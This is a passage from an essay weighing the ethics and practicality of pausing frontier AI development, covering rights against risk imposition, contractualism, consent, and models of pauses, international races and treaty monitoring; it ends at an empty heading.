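Adding up deaths leaves out who caused them and whether the people who died had agreed to the danger. Häggström uses a taxi ride to show why both matter. A man is riding with his two closest relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car. The man declines. Most people would say a driver who jumped without asking had wronged his passengers, even if the car landed safely.

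The rights-based case for restraint is that AI developers, like that driver, are gambling with other people's lives for a benefit those people never asked for. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then about to release GPT-5. He thinks three differences strengthen Altman's duty to hold back: nobody can give a reliable probability for the AI risk, far more is at stake, and the driver at least asks permission.

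The missing permission clearly does, but the higher stakes may not, because AI could also do far more good than saving someone five minutes. Suppose one passenger is having a heart attack, and reaching the hospital five minutes sooner would raise her chance of survival from 50% to 60%. The jump would now save 0.1 lives in expectation and lose about 0.04, which is much closer to how Bostrom sees superintelligence. The other passengers could still expect the driver to ask them first, so the trivial benefit in the original case explains only part of what is wrong with jumping the bridge.

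### When a risk violates a right

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's case of someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man. The gun doesn't fire, and the man is unharmed and never finds out, yet the act seems to violate his rights. The player's enjoyment, however great, couldn't justify it, a bystander could use force to stop it, and a court could punish it. If people have a right against risk as well as against harm, a developer might violate everyone's rights by launching a system, even if the launch turns out well.

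Almost everything people do puts others at some risk. Making toast could start a fire that kills a neighbour, though Smith puts the chance at no more than about one in billions. If every risk of death violated a right, nobody would be allowed to drive a car or use a toaster. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this problem in 1974 when he asked how small the probability of such a harm could be and still violate someone's rights.

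One answer is that a risk violates rights only if it exceeds some threshold. According to Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the most common proposals for a negligible risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and few go above 1 in 10,000. The 10% median in the latest AI Impacts survey is a thousand times 1 in 10,000, while the superforecasters' old estimate for 2030, one in a million, doesn't exceed any of these thresholds. As long as forecasters disagree this much, a threshold does little to settle whether the risk from frontier AI violates rights.

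A risk threshold also ignores the reason for taking the risk. Smith imagines Russian roulette played with a revolver picked from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet. Each revolver has six chambers, so the risk is 1 in 600,000. That is below many thresholds, but playing the game on a sleeping man is still wrong. A developer who took the same risk with everyone's life to make a chatbot slightly funnier would also seem to wrong people, whereas one who took it to cure malaria might not.

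Another problem appears when someone spreads a risk over many people. In an example by the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump a chemical in a pond, giving his one neighbour a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm, or in a river, giving each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between those two chances, only dumping in the pond violates anyone's rights, even though dumping in the river has about a 63% chance of harming somebody.

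A rule based only on each person's risk gives even stranger results for extinction. It would treat a one-in-a-million chance that AI kills everyone the same as a pollutant that gives all 8 billion people a separate one-in-a-million chance of death. The pollutant would almost certainly kill about 8,000 people, while the AI would almost certainly kill nobody but might end humanity.

McCarthy accepts that every risk imposed on someone infringes a right, but denies that every infringement is wrong. Someone who suddenly falls ill may take a stranger's medicine without asking if that is the only way to survive. By the same reasoning, a developer could admit to infringing everyone's rights and argue that the cures are worth it. Whether they are depends on how large the risk is and how much good AI would do. McCarthy's view also has an awkward result for small risks. If one person's wish to make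 toast can outweigh a neighbour's right not to be put at risk, that right must be very weak.

McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, adds that people who impose a risk must, at least sometimes, compensate anyone it harms. Society often tolerates dangerous activities partly because victims can be compensated, which is why drivers carry insurance. A company could compensate the victims of a cyberattack by its model, but after human extinction nobody would be left to receive compensation.

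Smith proposes judging a risk by normalcy as well as probability. Roughly, a harm is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. If a toaster kills the neighbour, something must have gone wrong, such as a fault in the wiring. If the one loaded revolver fires, nothing has gone wrong, because each gun and chamber was as likely to come up as any other. This explains why playing Russian roulette is worse than making toast, even when the odds of killing someone are the same.

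People disagree about whether an AI catastrophe would be abnormal in this sense. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence built with current methods would ordinarily kill everyone. If they are right, launching one resembles roulette. A developer who understood its system well, and had several independent safeguards that would all have to fail, could claim that its launch was closer to the toaster case. Normalcy therefore supports rules that make developers show how their systems work, since a low probability that nobody can explain would not be enough.

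### A fair share of the risks and benefits

Hansson looks for an answer in how people share risks and benefits. He starts from the presumption that nobody may expose others to risk, then asks what could override it. It isn't enough for the total benefit to exceed the total risk, because that standard would let a factory endanger its neighbours' health to benefit the rest of the country. But a rule that every risk must benefit the person who bears it would ban driving, since pedestrians gain nothing from the strangers' journeys that endanger them.

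His solution is to let people exchange risks. A pedestrian gains from being allowed to drive, and in return accepts that others may drive too. People can also exchange different risks, as when two towns each accept a factory whose products the other uses. Hansson concludes that someone may expose a person to a risk only if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A system is not fair if one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be alone.

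Frontier AI does poorly on reciprocity, because hardly anyone can expose its developers to a comparable danger in return. It might still pass Hansson's test if the benefits reached everyone. Suppose AI would prevent every ordinary death, but launching it this year instead of next would add two percentage points to the risk of extinction. A patient with a 30% chance of dying within the year would gain from the earlier launch, but a 25-year-old man with a 0.2% chance would lose. Hansson's test requires an advantage for each person exposed, so the man's loss is enough to rule out the earlier launch.

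The test seems useful only if each major risk has to improve the system's balance of benefits and risks for the people who bear it. A developer could reply that the young man already gains enormously from technology as a whole, including medicines that others took risks to test. He does, but counting those gains would justify almost any new danger, because the benefits of vaccines and electricity could outweigh it.

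It also matters when people receive the benefits. If medicines reach poor countries fifteen years late, people there bear the full risk of extinction from the first day but have to wait for the medicines. To meet Hansson's standard, a developer would need to lower the risk and commit to supplying the medicines quickly and cheaply. Few proposals for release tests include such a condition, though many people would probably think it fair.

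### Judging by prospects beforehand or outcomes afterwards

Contractualism, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed it, holds that an act is right if nobody could reasonably reject the principles that permit it. People can object only on their own behalf, and the strongest individual objection wins. A thousand mild headaches therefore never outweigh one death. Contractualists disagree about whether to measure an objection by a person's prospects before the act (*ex ante*) or by what happens to her afterwards (*ex post*).

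Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the first view through a case by its main defender, Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The safe one saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. The risky one leaves each child completely healthy with a 99.9% chance and fails with a 0.1% chance, killing about 1,000 children in total. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, each child's prospects are:

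Safe vaccine: 8

Risky vaccine: 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99

Every parent thinking only of their own child would choose the risky vaccine. Frick concludes that the doctors' choice to use it is justifiable to each child, including those who die, because it was in that child's interest when the doctors had to decide.

The same reasoning can permit a gamble on superintelligence. On Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years of life after a successful launch, even a child who would otherwise live another 70 years has a higher life expectancy if we launch now than if we never launch, as long as the risk of the launch killing everyone is below 95%. If those were the only options, a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would still raise the life expectancy of every person alive, and nobody could reasonably object to it.

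Waiting a few years is usually also an option, and people's interests differ over whether to wait. In the two-point example above, the young man's prospects are 1.8 points worse if the developer launches this year, while the patient's are 28 points worse if it waits. The patient has the stronger objection, so the *ex ante* view favours an early launch, even though launching early would kill 164 million people in expectation and save at most 62 million. Hansson reaches the opposite verdict from the same numbers because he lets each person who is made worse off refuse, while Frick's view satisfies the strongest objection.

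*Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) describes two further problems. The first comes from a case by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau. A hundred labourers are about to work in a field that contains one unexploded mine. Only one villager can clear it, and doing so will give her pneumonia. The explosion would be ten times as bad for its victim as pneumonia would be for her. But each labourer has only a 1% chance of being the victim, so each one's objection is a tenth as strong as hers. She may therefore leave the mine in place, even though one of the labourers will step on it.

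For AI, this means a small, certain cost to a developer can outweigh a danger to everyone. If an untested model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, avoiding that risk is worth about $10 to a person whose life economists value at $10 million. An engineer who would lose a $1,000 bonus because of a safety test therefore has a much stronger objection than any one of the 8 billion people the test would protect, even though the protection is worth $80 billion to them in total.

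Suikkanen's other problem concerns forced medical experiments. Suppose a government picks a few people at random each year and forces them to take part in painful and dangerous research. If the research saves enough lives, everyone's prospects improve, so nobody could reject the scheme beforehand, yet almost everyone would still call it wrong. An AI launch is easier to defend in one way, because extinction would kill everyone together and nobody would survive at the victims' expense. But people exposed to the risk from AI have the same complaint as people in the experiment, that they were forced to take part.

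Contractualists who judge by outcomes would not let the developer discount that complaint. If a launch killed people, each victim could object to losing her life, and the developer could not answer that her death had been unlikely. Smaller benefits to other people, such as greater wealth, would not answer her objection either, however many people received them, because none of those people would lose as much by waiting as she would lose by dying.

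The resistance is weaker than this suggests when lives are at stake on both sides. A woman who dies of cancer during a pause can complain of losing her life, just as someone killed by AI could. Deaths from delay may even be more certain. If AI can save people, a year's delay will almost surely lead to someone's death, whereas a launch with a 10% risk of extinction will probably kill nobody. Defenders of restraint can answer that contractualists judge general principles, not single acts. A principle that allowed developers to launch whenever the risk was 10% would lead to about a 90% chance of extinction after 22 launches, if the risks were independent.

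Judging by outcomes is also too strict in ordinary life. In the virus case, it would require the doctors to paralyse a million legs to avoid any deaths, and it makes air travel and bridge building hard to justify. Suikkanen's compromise still judges by outcomes but also counts the burden of living under risk. It would let people who survived a reckless launch complain that someone had put them in danger, as most passengers would if the taxi landed safely.

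*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk instead of by ignorance. This would be difficult to apply to AI. In 1945, some people feared that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The laws of physics already determined whether it would, although nobody yet knew the answer. The same may be true of whether today's training methods lead to deadly systems. If so, the objective risk is close to either zero or one, and people have either no complaint about a launch or a complaint at nearly full strength.

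Neither main version of contractualism gives much support to arguments from future generations. Curran argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that the case for prioritizing the far future conflicts with views on which it is doubtful that different people's claims can be added up. Almost no individual future person has a strong claim, and on these views 10¹⁶ weak claims do not combine into a strong one. A contractualist who wants to restrain AI therefore has to rely mainly on the claims of people now alive.

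### What would count as consent

If the gamble is wrong because people haven't agreed to it, asking for their consent might make it acceptable. In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. Applied to AI, this would give every person on Earth a veto, and Häggström accepts that such a rule would amount to a prohibition. It would also stop far more than AI, since, as Hansson points out, people could veto each other's cars and heating, leaving society in a stalemate. Any patient whose treatment would be delayed by a pause could veto that too.

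Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts John Rawls, who thought they would choose the arrangement that is best for the worst off, with John Harsanyi, who thought they would choose the one with the highest expected well-being. Rawls's version leads back to the maximin rule, and Harsanyi's to calculations like Bostrom's. Imagining an agreement therefore doesn't settle the dispute about AI, because the result depends on the attitude to risk that the imagined people are assumed to have.

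Häggström asks for democratic consent. In his 2025 paper, he wanted elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and said that no such elections existed. He later set the standard at a solid majority of the world's population. A vote in one country would not meet that standard. Even a unanimous vote in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people, would leave almost everyone who bears the risk without a say.

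A majority normally cannot vote away someone else's rights. If five patients who needed transplants outvoted a healthy visitor, the surgeon still could not take his organs. A vote to launch AI would be fairer than that because its supporters would share the danger. But they might not share it equally, because an electorate with many old and sick voters could choose an early launch that was bad for children, who cannot vote. Democratic consent would make a launch much easier to justify, but some objections would remain.

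The best-known demand for public permission is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Tens of thousands of people signed within days, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and public figures from the American left and right. The signatures show support across political lines, but people who sign a petition are self-selected and cannot speak for everyone else.

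The institute also polled 2,000 American adults and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured the present course of fast development with little regulation. A group campaigning for a ban commissioned the poll, and people are more likely to agree with a question about proof of safety when it doesn't mention those who might die while waiting. Even so, the gap is too large for wording to explain easily. The poll is good evidence that Americans had not consented to the race towards superintelligence, but weaker evidence that they would accept a long pause if told that it might delay a cure for cancer.

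Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery is also weakest on consent. It works well as a point about risk, because waiting is dangerous in both cases. But a surgical patient hears the odds and can then get a second opinion, wait until the surgeon has more experience, or refuse, and her choice doesn't commit anyone else to surgery. Launching a superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk at once, including people who had said no.

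Surgeons sometimes operate without consent when a patient is unconscious and will die before anyone can ask her. Most people are awake, expect to live for decades, and can answer, which weakens the argument that 170,000 deaths a day put humanity in a similar emergency. The exception fits the dying best, but many of them could also say what they want. Anyone who uses a calculation of life expectancy to decide when to launch needs to address consent, even if the calculation itself doesn't include it.

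### Causing deaths and failing to prevent them

So far the objection has concerned people whom AI might kill. Disease causes the deaths during a delay, so if killing is worse than letting die, those deaths should count for less than deaths caused by AI.

Applying Viscusi and Zeckhauser's method for drugs to AI shows how much the distinction between causing and allowing deaths could matter. Suppose a one-year delay cuts the risk of extinction by 0.5 percentage points, saving 41 million lives in expectation, but AI would have prevented all 62 million ordinary deaths that year. The delay is a mistake if every death counts equally, but it is right if a death that the developer causes counts more than about 1.5 times as much as one that it allows.

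Opponents of a pause reply that a ban does more than let people die, because it stops others from saving them. They compare it to holding a gun to a surgeon's head while her patient bleeds to death. On this view, a government that forbids companies to develop life-saving AI is much closer to the gunman than to a passer-by who ignores a drowning child.

The reply does not work against a developer who holds back voluntarily. People do not normally blame a scientist for retiring a year before she would have found a cure, and nobody has a right to make her keep working. They do blame a factory whose fumes give its neighbours cancer. A developer may have stronger duties if it has already begun to help, just as a surgeon must not walk out halfway through an operation. Withdrawing a diagnostic system that hospitals depend on would therefore be harder to defend than postponing the training of a new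 one.

A state that forbids others to act does need a justification, which depends on what the rescuers were about to do. Suppose a swimmer is trapped below a dam, and the only way to reach him in time is to open a gate that might flood a village. The police stop the rescuers, and the swimmer drowns. The police have blocked a rescue, but the rescuers had no right to save him by risking the villagers' lives, so the police have not wronged him as the gunman wronged the patient.

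Whether a state is wrong to block a rescue therefore depends on whether developers may impose the risk. If they may, a state that stops them is interfering with a legitimate rescue and bears heavy responsibility for the resulting deaths. If they may not, the state is protecting people from them. Andreessen's charge of murder depends on the assumption that developers may impose the risk.

The state's defence covers only the dangerous part of the rescue. If the police also stopped a second crew that was about to throw the swimmer a rope, they could not justify it by the danger to the village. A government that bans all AI research to prevent superintelligence also stops people from designing cancer drugs with specialised models, which does not risk extinction. The government is much more responsible for the deaths of patients those drugs would have saved than for the deaths of patients whom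 only a superintelligence could have saved.

States also have duties that companies lack. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases a state's obligation to regulate dangerous AI on the right to life, which it treats as the source of the other human rights. It also notes that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI encourages states to use effective AI systems to improve health and protect the right to life. A government that takes this right seriously therefore has reason both to restrain dangerous systems and to get useful ones to patients quickly.

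### The rights a ban may infringe

Scientists can object that a ban infringes the freedom to investigate questions and publish the answers. How much a constraint infringes this freedom depends on what it forbids. A cap on computation limits what a company may build, but anyone may still study how such systems work. MIRI's draft treaty goes further, because it would restrict research on training methods. A researcher who writes down a more efficient method has not directly endangered anyone, and governments have long suppressed ideas they found threatening.

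Defenders of such a restriction argue that others could use the published method to build a superintelligence. Free inquiry has never included a right to do anything one likes in research, and even a trial that would save thousands of lives normally needs its subjects' consent. That argument works well against a dangerous experiment, but less well against a paper, which does harm only if someone else acts on it. Controlling the few companies that could train such a system is easier to justify than silencing everyone who might help them. But if controls on the companies would fail, it would be hard to keep preferring them to limits on publication.

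Patients can object that a ban takes away their chance of treatment. Their claim is strongest when they want to risk their own lives, so many people sympathise with dying patients who ask for experimental drugs. The law gives these patients only limited support. In 2007 an American appeals court found no constitutional right to drugs the FDA had not approved, although in 2018 Congress gave terminally ill patients a narrow way to request them.

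Unlike a drug that one patient chooses to take, a superintelligence would endanger people who want no part of it, so the right to accept a risk for oneself gives no one the right to launch it. The right to accept one's own risks does support access to medical AI whose failures would harm only the patients who choose it. Withdrawing a working system from a hospital takes away something patients already have, whereas a pause in training deprives them of the prospect of treatments that nobody has invented yet. Few people believe they have a right to make others invent things for them.

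### How many lives would be enough

Few philosophers think that rights hold whatever the consequences. Smith notes that even Nozick, who came close to this view, allowed that people might infringe a right to avert "catastrophic moral horror". Threshold deontology holds that people must respect rights unless doing so would lead to sufficiently great harm. On this view, a surgeon may not kill one person to save five, but perhaps she may do so to save a million.

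Nobody has found a principled way to set the threshold. Wherever it is set, one more life will turn a forbidden killing into a permitted one, although a single life seems too small a difference to do that. Most defenders of a threshold accept a vague boundary. The vagueness matters little when five lives are at stake, or all of humanity, but many calculations about AI involve numbers in between.

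Both sides can claim the exception. A developer may say that 62 million deaths a year are already a moral horror, and that this justifies exposing people to a risk they never accepted. A government may say the same of extinction and use it to justify a ban that blocks medical rescues. Suppose both actions count as killing, and that killing is permissible only if it saves a certain number of people for each one killed. If AI would prevent all ordinary deaths, these are the results for a one-year delay:

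| Lives that must be saved for each life taken | The developer may launch if waiting would cut the risk by less than | The state may forbid the launch if waiting would cut the risk by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 points | 0.75 points |
| 10 | 0.075 points | 7.5 points |
| 100 | 0.0075 points | 75 points |

The first row is the ordinary break-even calculation. The other rows contain a wide range in which neither side may act. If ten lives must be saved for each one taken, and waiting would cut the risk by one percentage point, the developer may not launch and the state may not stop it. A strong commitment to rights therefore doesn't automatically favour restraint, because it favours whichever side is not doing the killing.

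This deadlock disappears if the launch violates people's rights. A bystander may take the gun from someone playing Russian roulette without proving that this will save ten lives for each one lost, because the player had no right to pull the trigger. By the same reasoning, a state could stop a launch even if the risk were much smaller than the figures in the last column. The stricter figures would still apply to any part of the ban that stopped harmless research and led to patients' deaths.

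The developer's claim that ordinary deaths justify a gamble would also justify policies most people reject. If 62 million deaths a year were enough to suspend rights, a government would be justified in forcing people into dangerous medical experiments whenever it expected the results to save enough lives. Anyone who rejects such experiments needs to explain why a company may endanger everyone for the same purpose.

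A government ban is certain to infringe rights, but the catastrophe it is meant to prevent may never happen. If any chance of extinction were enough to override those rights, a government could justify almost any emergency power by citing the risk of superintelligence. One limit is the number of deaths a restriction can be expected to prevent. Reducing the probability of extinction by one percentage point would meet most thresholds for restricting a company's freedom to train a model, but reducing it by one in a billion would meet very few.

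The threshold should also be lower for lesser infringements. Making a company wait six weeks while inspectors test its model is a much milder infringement than imprisoning researchers or closing a hospital's diagnostic service, so saving far fewer lives would justify it.

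## Whether a pause would deliver the lives it promises

A pause keeps companies from training a dangerous model, but they can train the same model when the pause ends. A pause saves lives only if people use the time to make the model safer or prepare for it, and if nobody else builds it first.

### How time turns into safety

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer whose computing power doubles every six months. The developer divides this power among serving customers, making AI more capable, and researching safety. A regulator promises to enforce a risk ceiling and a development deadline. The ceiling limits the monthly chance of catastrophe, defined as people irreversibly losing control of AI. The deadline limits how late any advance may arrive, so that a rival cannot overtake.

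Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on safety productivity, or how much each month of safety research reduces the risk. Nobody has measured it. If a month of research halves the risk, the regulator can meet even a strict ceiling quickly, but if it removes only 1% of the remaining risk, halving the risk takes almost six years.

In Gan's model, the danger in any month is:

Danger = (danger of running the current model + danger of each advance × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

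Here *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. It starts at zero, and every extra 0.69 halves the danger of all later models.

Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The regulator allows up to 12 months of delay and caps the combined risk from three companies at about 4.8% a month. Without safety research, running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers must halve the danger almost six times. At Gan's benchmark productivity, and with all the developer's computing power, this would take about 17 months. The developer has at most 30 months (18 + 12), so if research is less than 57% as productive as the benchmark (17.2 ÷ 30), no policy can meet both the delay and risk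 limits.

Gan's learn-first policy keeps both if productivity is at least 69% of the benchmark. The developer spends a year on safety research alone, then makes the same advances at the original speed, a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, the developer needs only an eighth of that power for those advances, instead of half, and uses the rest for safety research. At the lowest productivity that allows this policy, the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

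Under the policy, customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. They get no services for the first 30 months, so a hospital that relied on the developer's models would lose access to them. Gan doesn't estimate the deaths this might cause. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the benchmark, a milder version would stop services for only 7.5 months and lose 4.1% of their five-year value. This version also leaves an 8% risk if productivity is at the benchmark.

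These inputs are examples and judgments, not measurements. They come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group offered the 18 months and the 75% as an example, and judged that regulation could lower the risk to about 40%. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a one-year pause and calculates how productive safety research must be to achieve it: each month of research at the usual level must remove 8.3% of all later danger. The fall to 8% is therefore not evidence that safety research works, because Gan assumes that it does.

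The result depends less on the 75%. If the risk at full speed were 5%, the same policy would lower it to about 0.3%. That reduction of about 4.7 percentage points is still several times what a one-year delay needs to break even.

### Early and late pauses

Slowing down increases the total danger from models in use, because they can cause a catastrophe in any month and a slower pace adds more months. It doesn't change the danger that comes with each advance, which exists because nobody knows how a stronger model will behave until someone trains it.

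Suppose a company plans five advances, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and running its models adds a 0.5% chance each month. If the advances take ten months, the total risk is about 14%. If they take twenty, the risk rises to about 18%, unless researchers use the extra time to reduce it. To bring it back to 14%, they would have to make each advance and each month of running the models about a quarter less dangerous.

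In Gan's scenario, an early pause usually does more good than a later one, because what researchers learn helps protect every later model. A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. The same kind of pause does harm if it begins after about month 17, because the current model is dangerous to run by then and few advances remain that new knowledge could make safer.

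Bostrom favours a late pause because he expects safety research to go faster once researchers can study more capable systems. Gan tests a version of this idea by assuming that research becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of early knowledge goes out of date. The best time to begin the pause is then month 9. Waiting until then lowers the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause, so waiting gains little even under assumptions that favour it.

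A late pause also requires someone to recognise the right moment. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, governments must control its use as well as further training. This is a good reason to stop somewhat before the calculated best date, but a weaker reason to stop today, because even an "early" pause in Gan's model begins when AI fully automates software engineering. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for that automation, and they disagree about whether slowing AI development aggressively would do good now.

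### Four ways to slow the leading companies

The AI Futures Project proposes four rules that the American government could impose on its own companies.

| Rule | Example | What inspectors must check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves outside customers | That nobody trains or improves models |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How each company uses its computing power |
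| Older models for AI research | Models at least nine months old | Which models help with the research |
| Risk limit | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | How dangerous each company's work is |

The project requires companies to publish their safety research because inspectors may struggle to tell it from work that makes AI more capable. A company that has to publish its results would share any gains with its competitors, so it has little reason to cheat. But the company might also keep its best methods out of the safety research, making that research less useful.

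According to the project, the risk limit would be best if regulators could run it well, because companies could comply by choosing safer designs as well as by slowing down. It would also be the easiest to abuse. Companies would press the assessors for low risk estimates, and a hostile government could press them for high ones.

A limit of 1% a month also allows a large total risk. If a company uses its full allowance for 18 months, the chance of catastrophe is:

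1 − 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 16.5%

Three companies with independent risks would have a combined risk of about 42%. If the limit slows one company enough that it needs 30 months, that company's total risk rises to 26%. The project calls its threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Companies might stay well below the limit for most of the period, but the rule doesn't require them to.

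If safety research achieves nothing, some of these rules raise the chance of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, the minimum shares would then raise it by 5.4 percentage points, because companies would spend longer with each dangerous model. Requiring companies to use older models for research would raise it by 16.8 points, because that rule slows them most near the end, when their models are most dangerous.

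### Rivals that carry on

The most common objection to a national pause is that China would take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and copy American methods, and a pause would leave them less to copy. MIRI's researchers expect a pause by the United States alone to gain only about six months.

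In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds to the earlier scenario a rival country that is less careful and six months behind. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29%, and a 12-month pause by both lowers it to 27%. An agreement therefore reduces the risk only slightly more in the first year, but it lets the pause continue without the rival overtaking the leader, and a 24-month pause by both lowers the risk to 7%.

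That last figure assumes the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes safely, perhaps because its AI can protect the others. If the rival's AI remains dangerous until the rival finishes too, the 24-month pause leaves a 79% risk. The case for a long pause thus depends heavily on what happens to slower and less careful developers afterwards.

Many critics think no such agreement is possible, because each country would gain by racing while the other paused. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that this depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. In their model, winning safely is worth 1 to a country, and losing to a rival that takes everything is worth 0. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both. For two equally capable countries that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, the formulas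 give these results:

| How bad a catastrophe is, compared with the value of winning | What each country should do |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | Race, even if the other pauses |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times | Pause if the other pauses, race if it races |
| More than 8.9 times | Pause, whatever the other does |

In the middle case an agreement can hold, but only if each government trusts the other to keep it. The lower limit falls from 1.6 to 0.8 if the loser still gets 30% of the benefits of winning, so a promise to share medicines and wealth could make a pause easier to agree on. Uneven capabilities make agreement harder, because the leader may prefer to pause but the weaker country may see a chance to overtake.

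Most people would say that human extinction is far more than nine times as bad as losing a race. Governments may still choose to race if they doubt the 15%. The model also treats each country as one rational person making a single decision, whereas presidents face elections and can reverse each other's policies. Roussel and colleagues cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety as a sign of growing concern, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, and the paper has not been through peer review. It shows that racing isn't always in a country's interest, but it doesn't show that today's governments would agree to stop.

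### Secret and military work

A government could sign an agreement to pause AI research, stop its companies, and continue the work in a military laboratory. To guard against this, MIRI proposes controlling the chips. Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. Inspectors would also interview researchers, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

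Controlling chips works less well as AI methods improve. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that continued for five years, a secret project could reach the same capability with 1/243 of the computation needed today. They therefore want to restrict research as well as training, though they dislike restricting research.

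Gan calculates how good the monitoring must be. In an example with invented values, each country gets 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 1 from an open race and 3.2 from cheating successfully. If inspectors have a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating is worth:

0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

A government then gains nothing on average by cheating, but one that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of success. Monitoring that deters a rational government may therefore still be too weak to prevent a catastrophe.

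The agreement also gets harder to maintain. Both countries keep adding chips, so the time a secret project would need to overtake the paused leader falls from 12 months at the start of the agreement to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors have to find the project sooner, which costs more. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive to be worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving its cost extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. Gan's example suggests that a pause of that length needs much cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips, though its dates are not forecasts.

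### Unused computing power

If companies keep buying chips during a pause, they can train much larger models as soon as it ends. The AI Futures Project worries that this could make AI advance extremely fast after an international agreement collapses, leaving researchers no time to react. Bostrom lists the same problem among the ways a pause can backfire.

One advantage of rapid progress after a pause is that companies spend fewer months with each dangerous model before the next. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing. This holds only if an advance is equally dangerous at any speed. If companies make more mistakes when they hurry, the benefit shrinks and could become a harm.

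Limiting how fast companies could resume would reduce this problem, as would using the spare chips for patients and safety research during the pause. The AI Futures Project suggests that each side of an international agreement should be able to destroy the other's computing power. Doing so would remove the stockpile if the agreement broke down, but it would also destroy machines that hospitals and laboratories use.

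### A pause that never ends

In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for three months, and that temporary measure became part of a permanent phase-out. An AI pause could also become permanent, especially if companies had to meet a strict standard of proof that their systems were safe before they could resume.

MIRI's researchers want their agreement to last as long as the danger does, potentially for decades. Their suggested conditions for ending it include a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems (problems in giving AI the goals its developers intend) and broad consensus that its methods work. These conditions reduce the chance of ending the halt too soon, but they set no deadline. The researchers reply that governments could end a long halt early if safety research went well.

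That reply assumes governments will want to end the pause. If a two-year pause has a 10% chance of lasting thirty years, its expected length is 4.8 years (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30), so the expected number of lives lost to the delay could more than double. The extra years might add little safety if researchers had already solved the easier problems. A fixed expiry date, with a vote needed to renew, would make an accidental permanent ban less likely, but the pause might then end before researchers are ready.

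### Enforcement that turns oppressive

As computation gets cheaper, enforcing a pause could mean monitoring ordinary people's computers. Governments could use the same powers to spy on opponents. They might also have to threaten countries that refused to join, which could lead to war. If enforcement had a 1% chance of starting a war that killed 100 million people, that risk would add one million expected deaths.

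MIRI's researchers accept that governments could abuse the agreement they propose, but think staying on the current course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they write, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. To prevent abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, control by several countries and public reporting.

The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and a few people would control it. It is a weaker justification for decades of surveillance if superintelligence is far off or governments could regulate its owners. The danger of oppression also depends on the kind of pause. Inspecting a few very large data centres for two years requires far less intrusive powers than enforcing a worldwide ban on research.

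### How likely compliance must be

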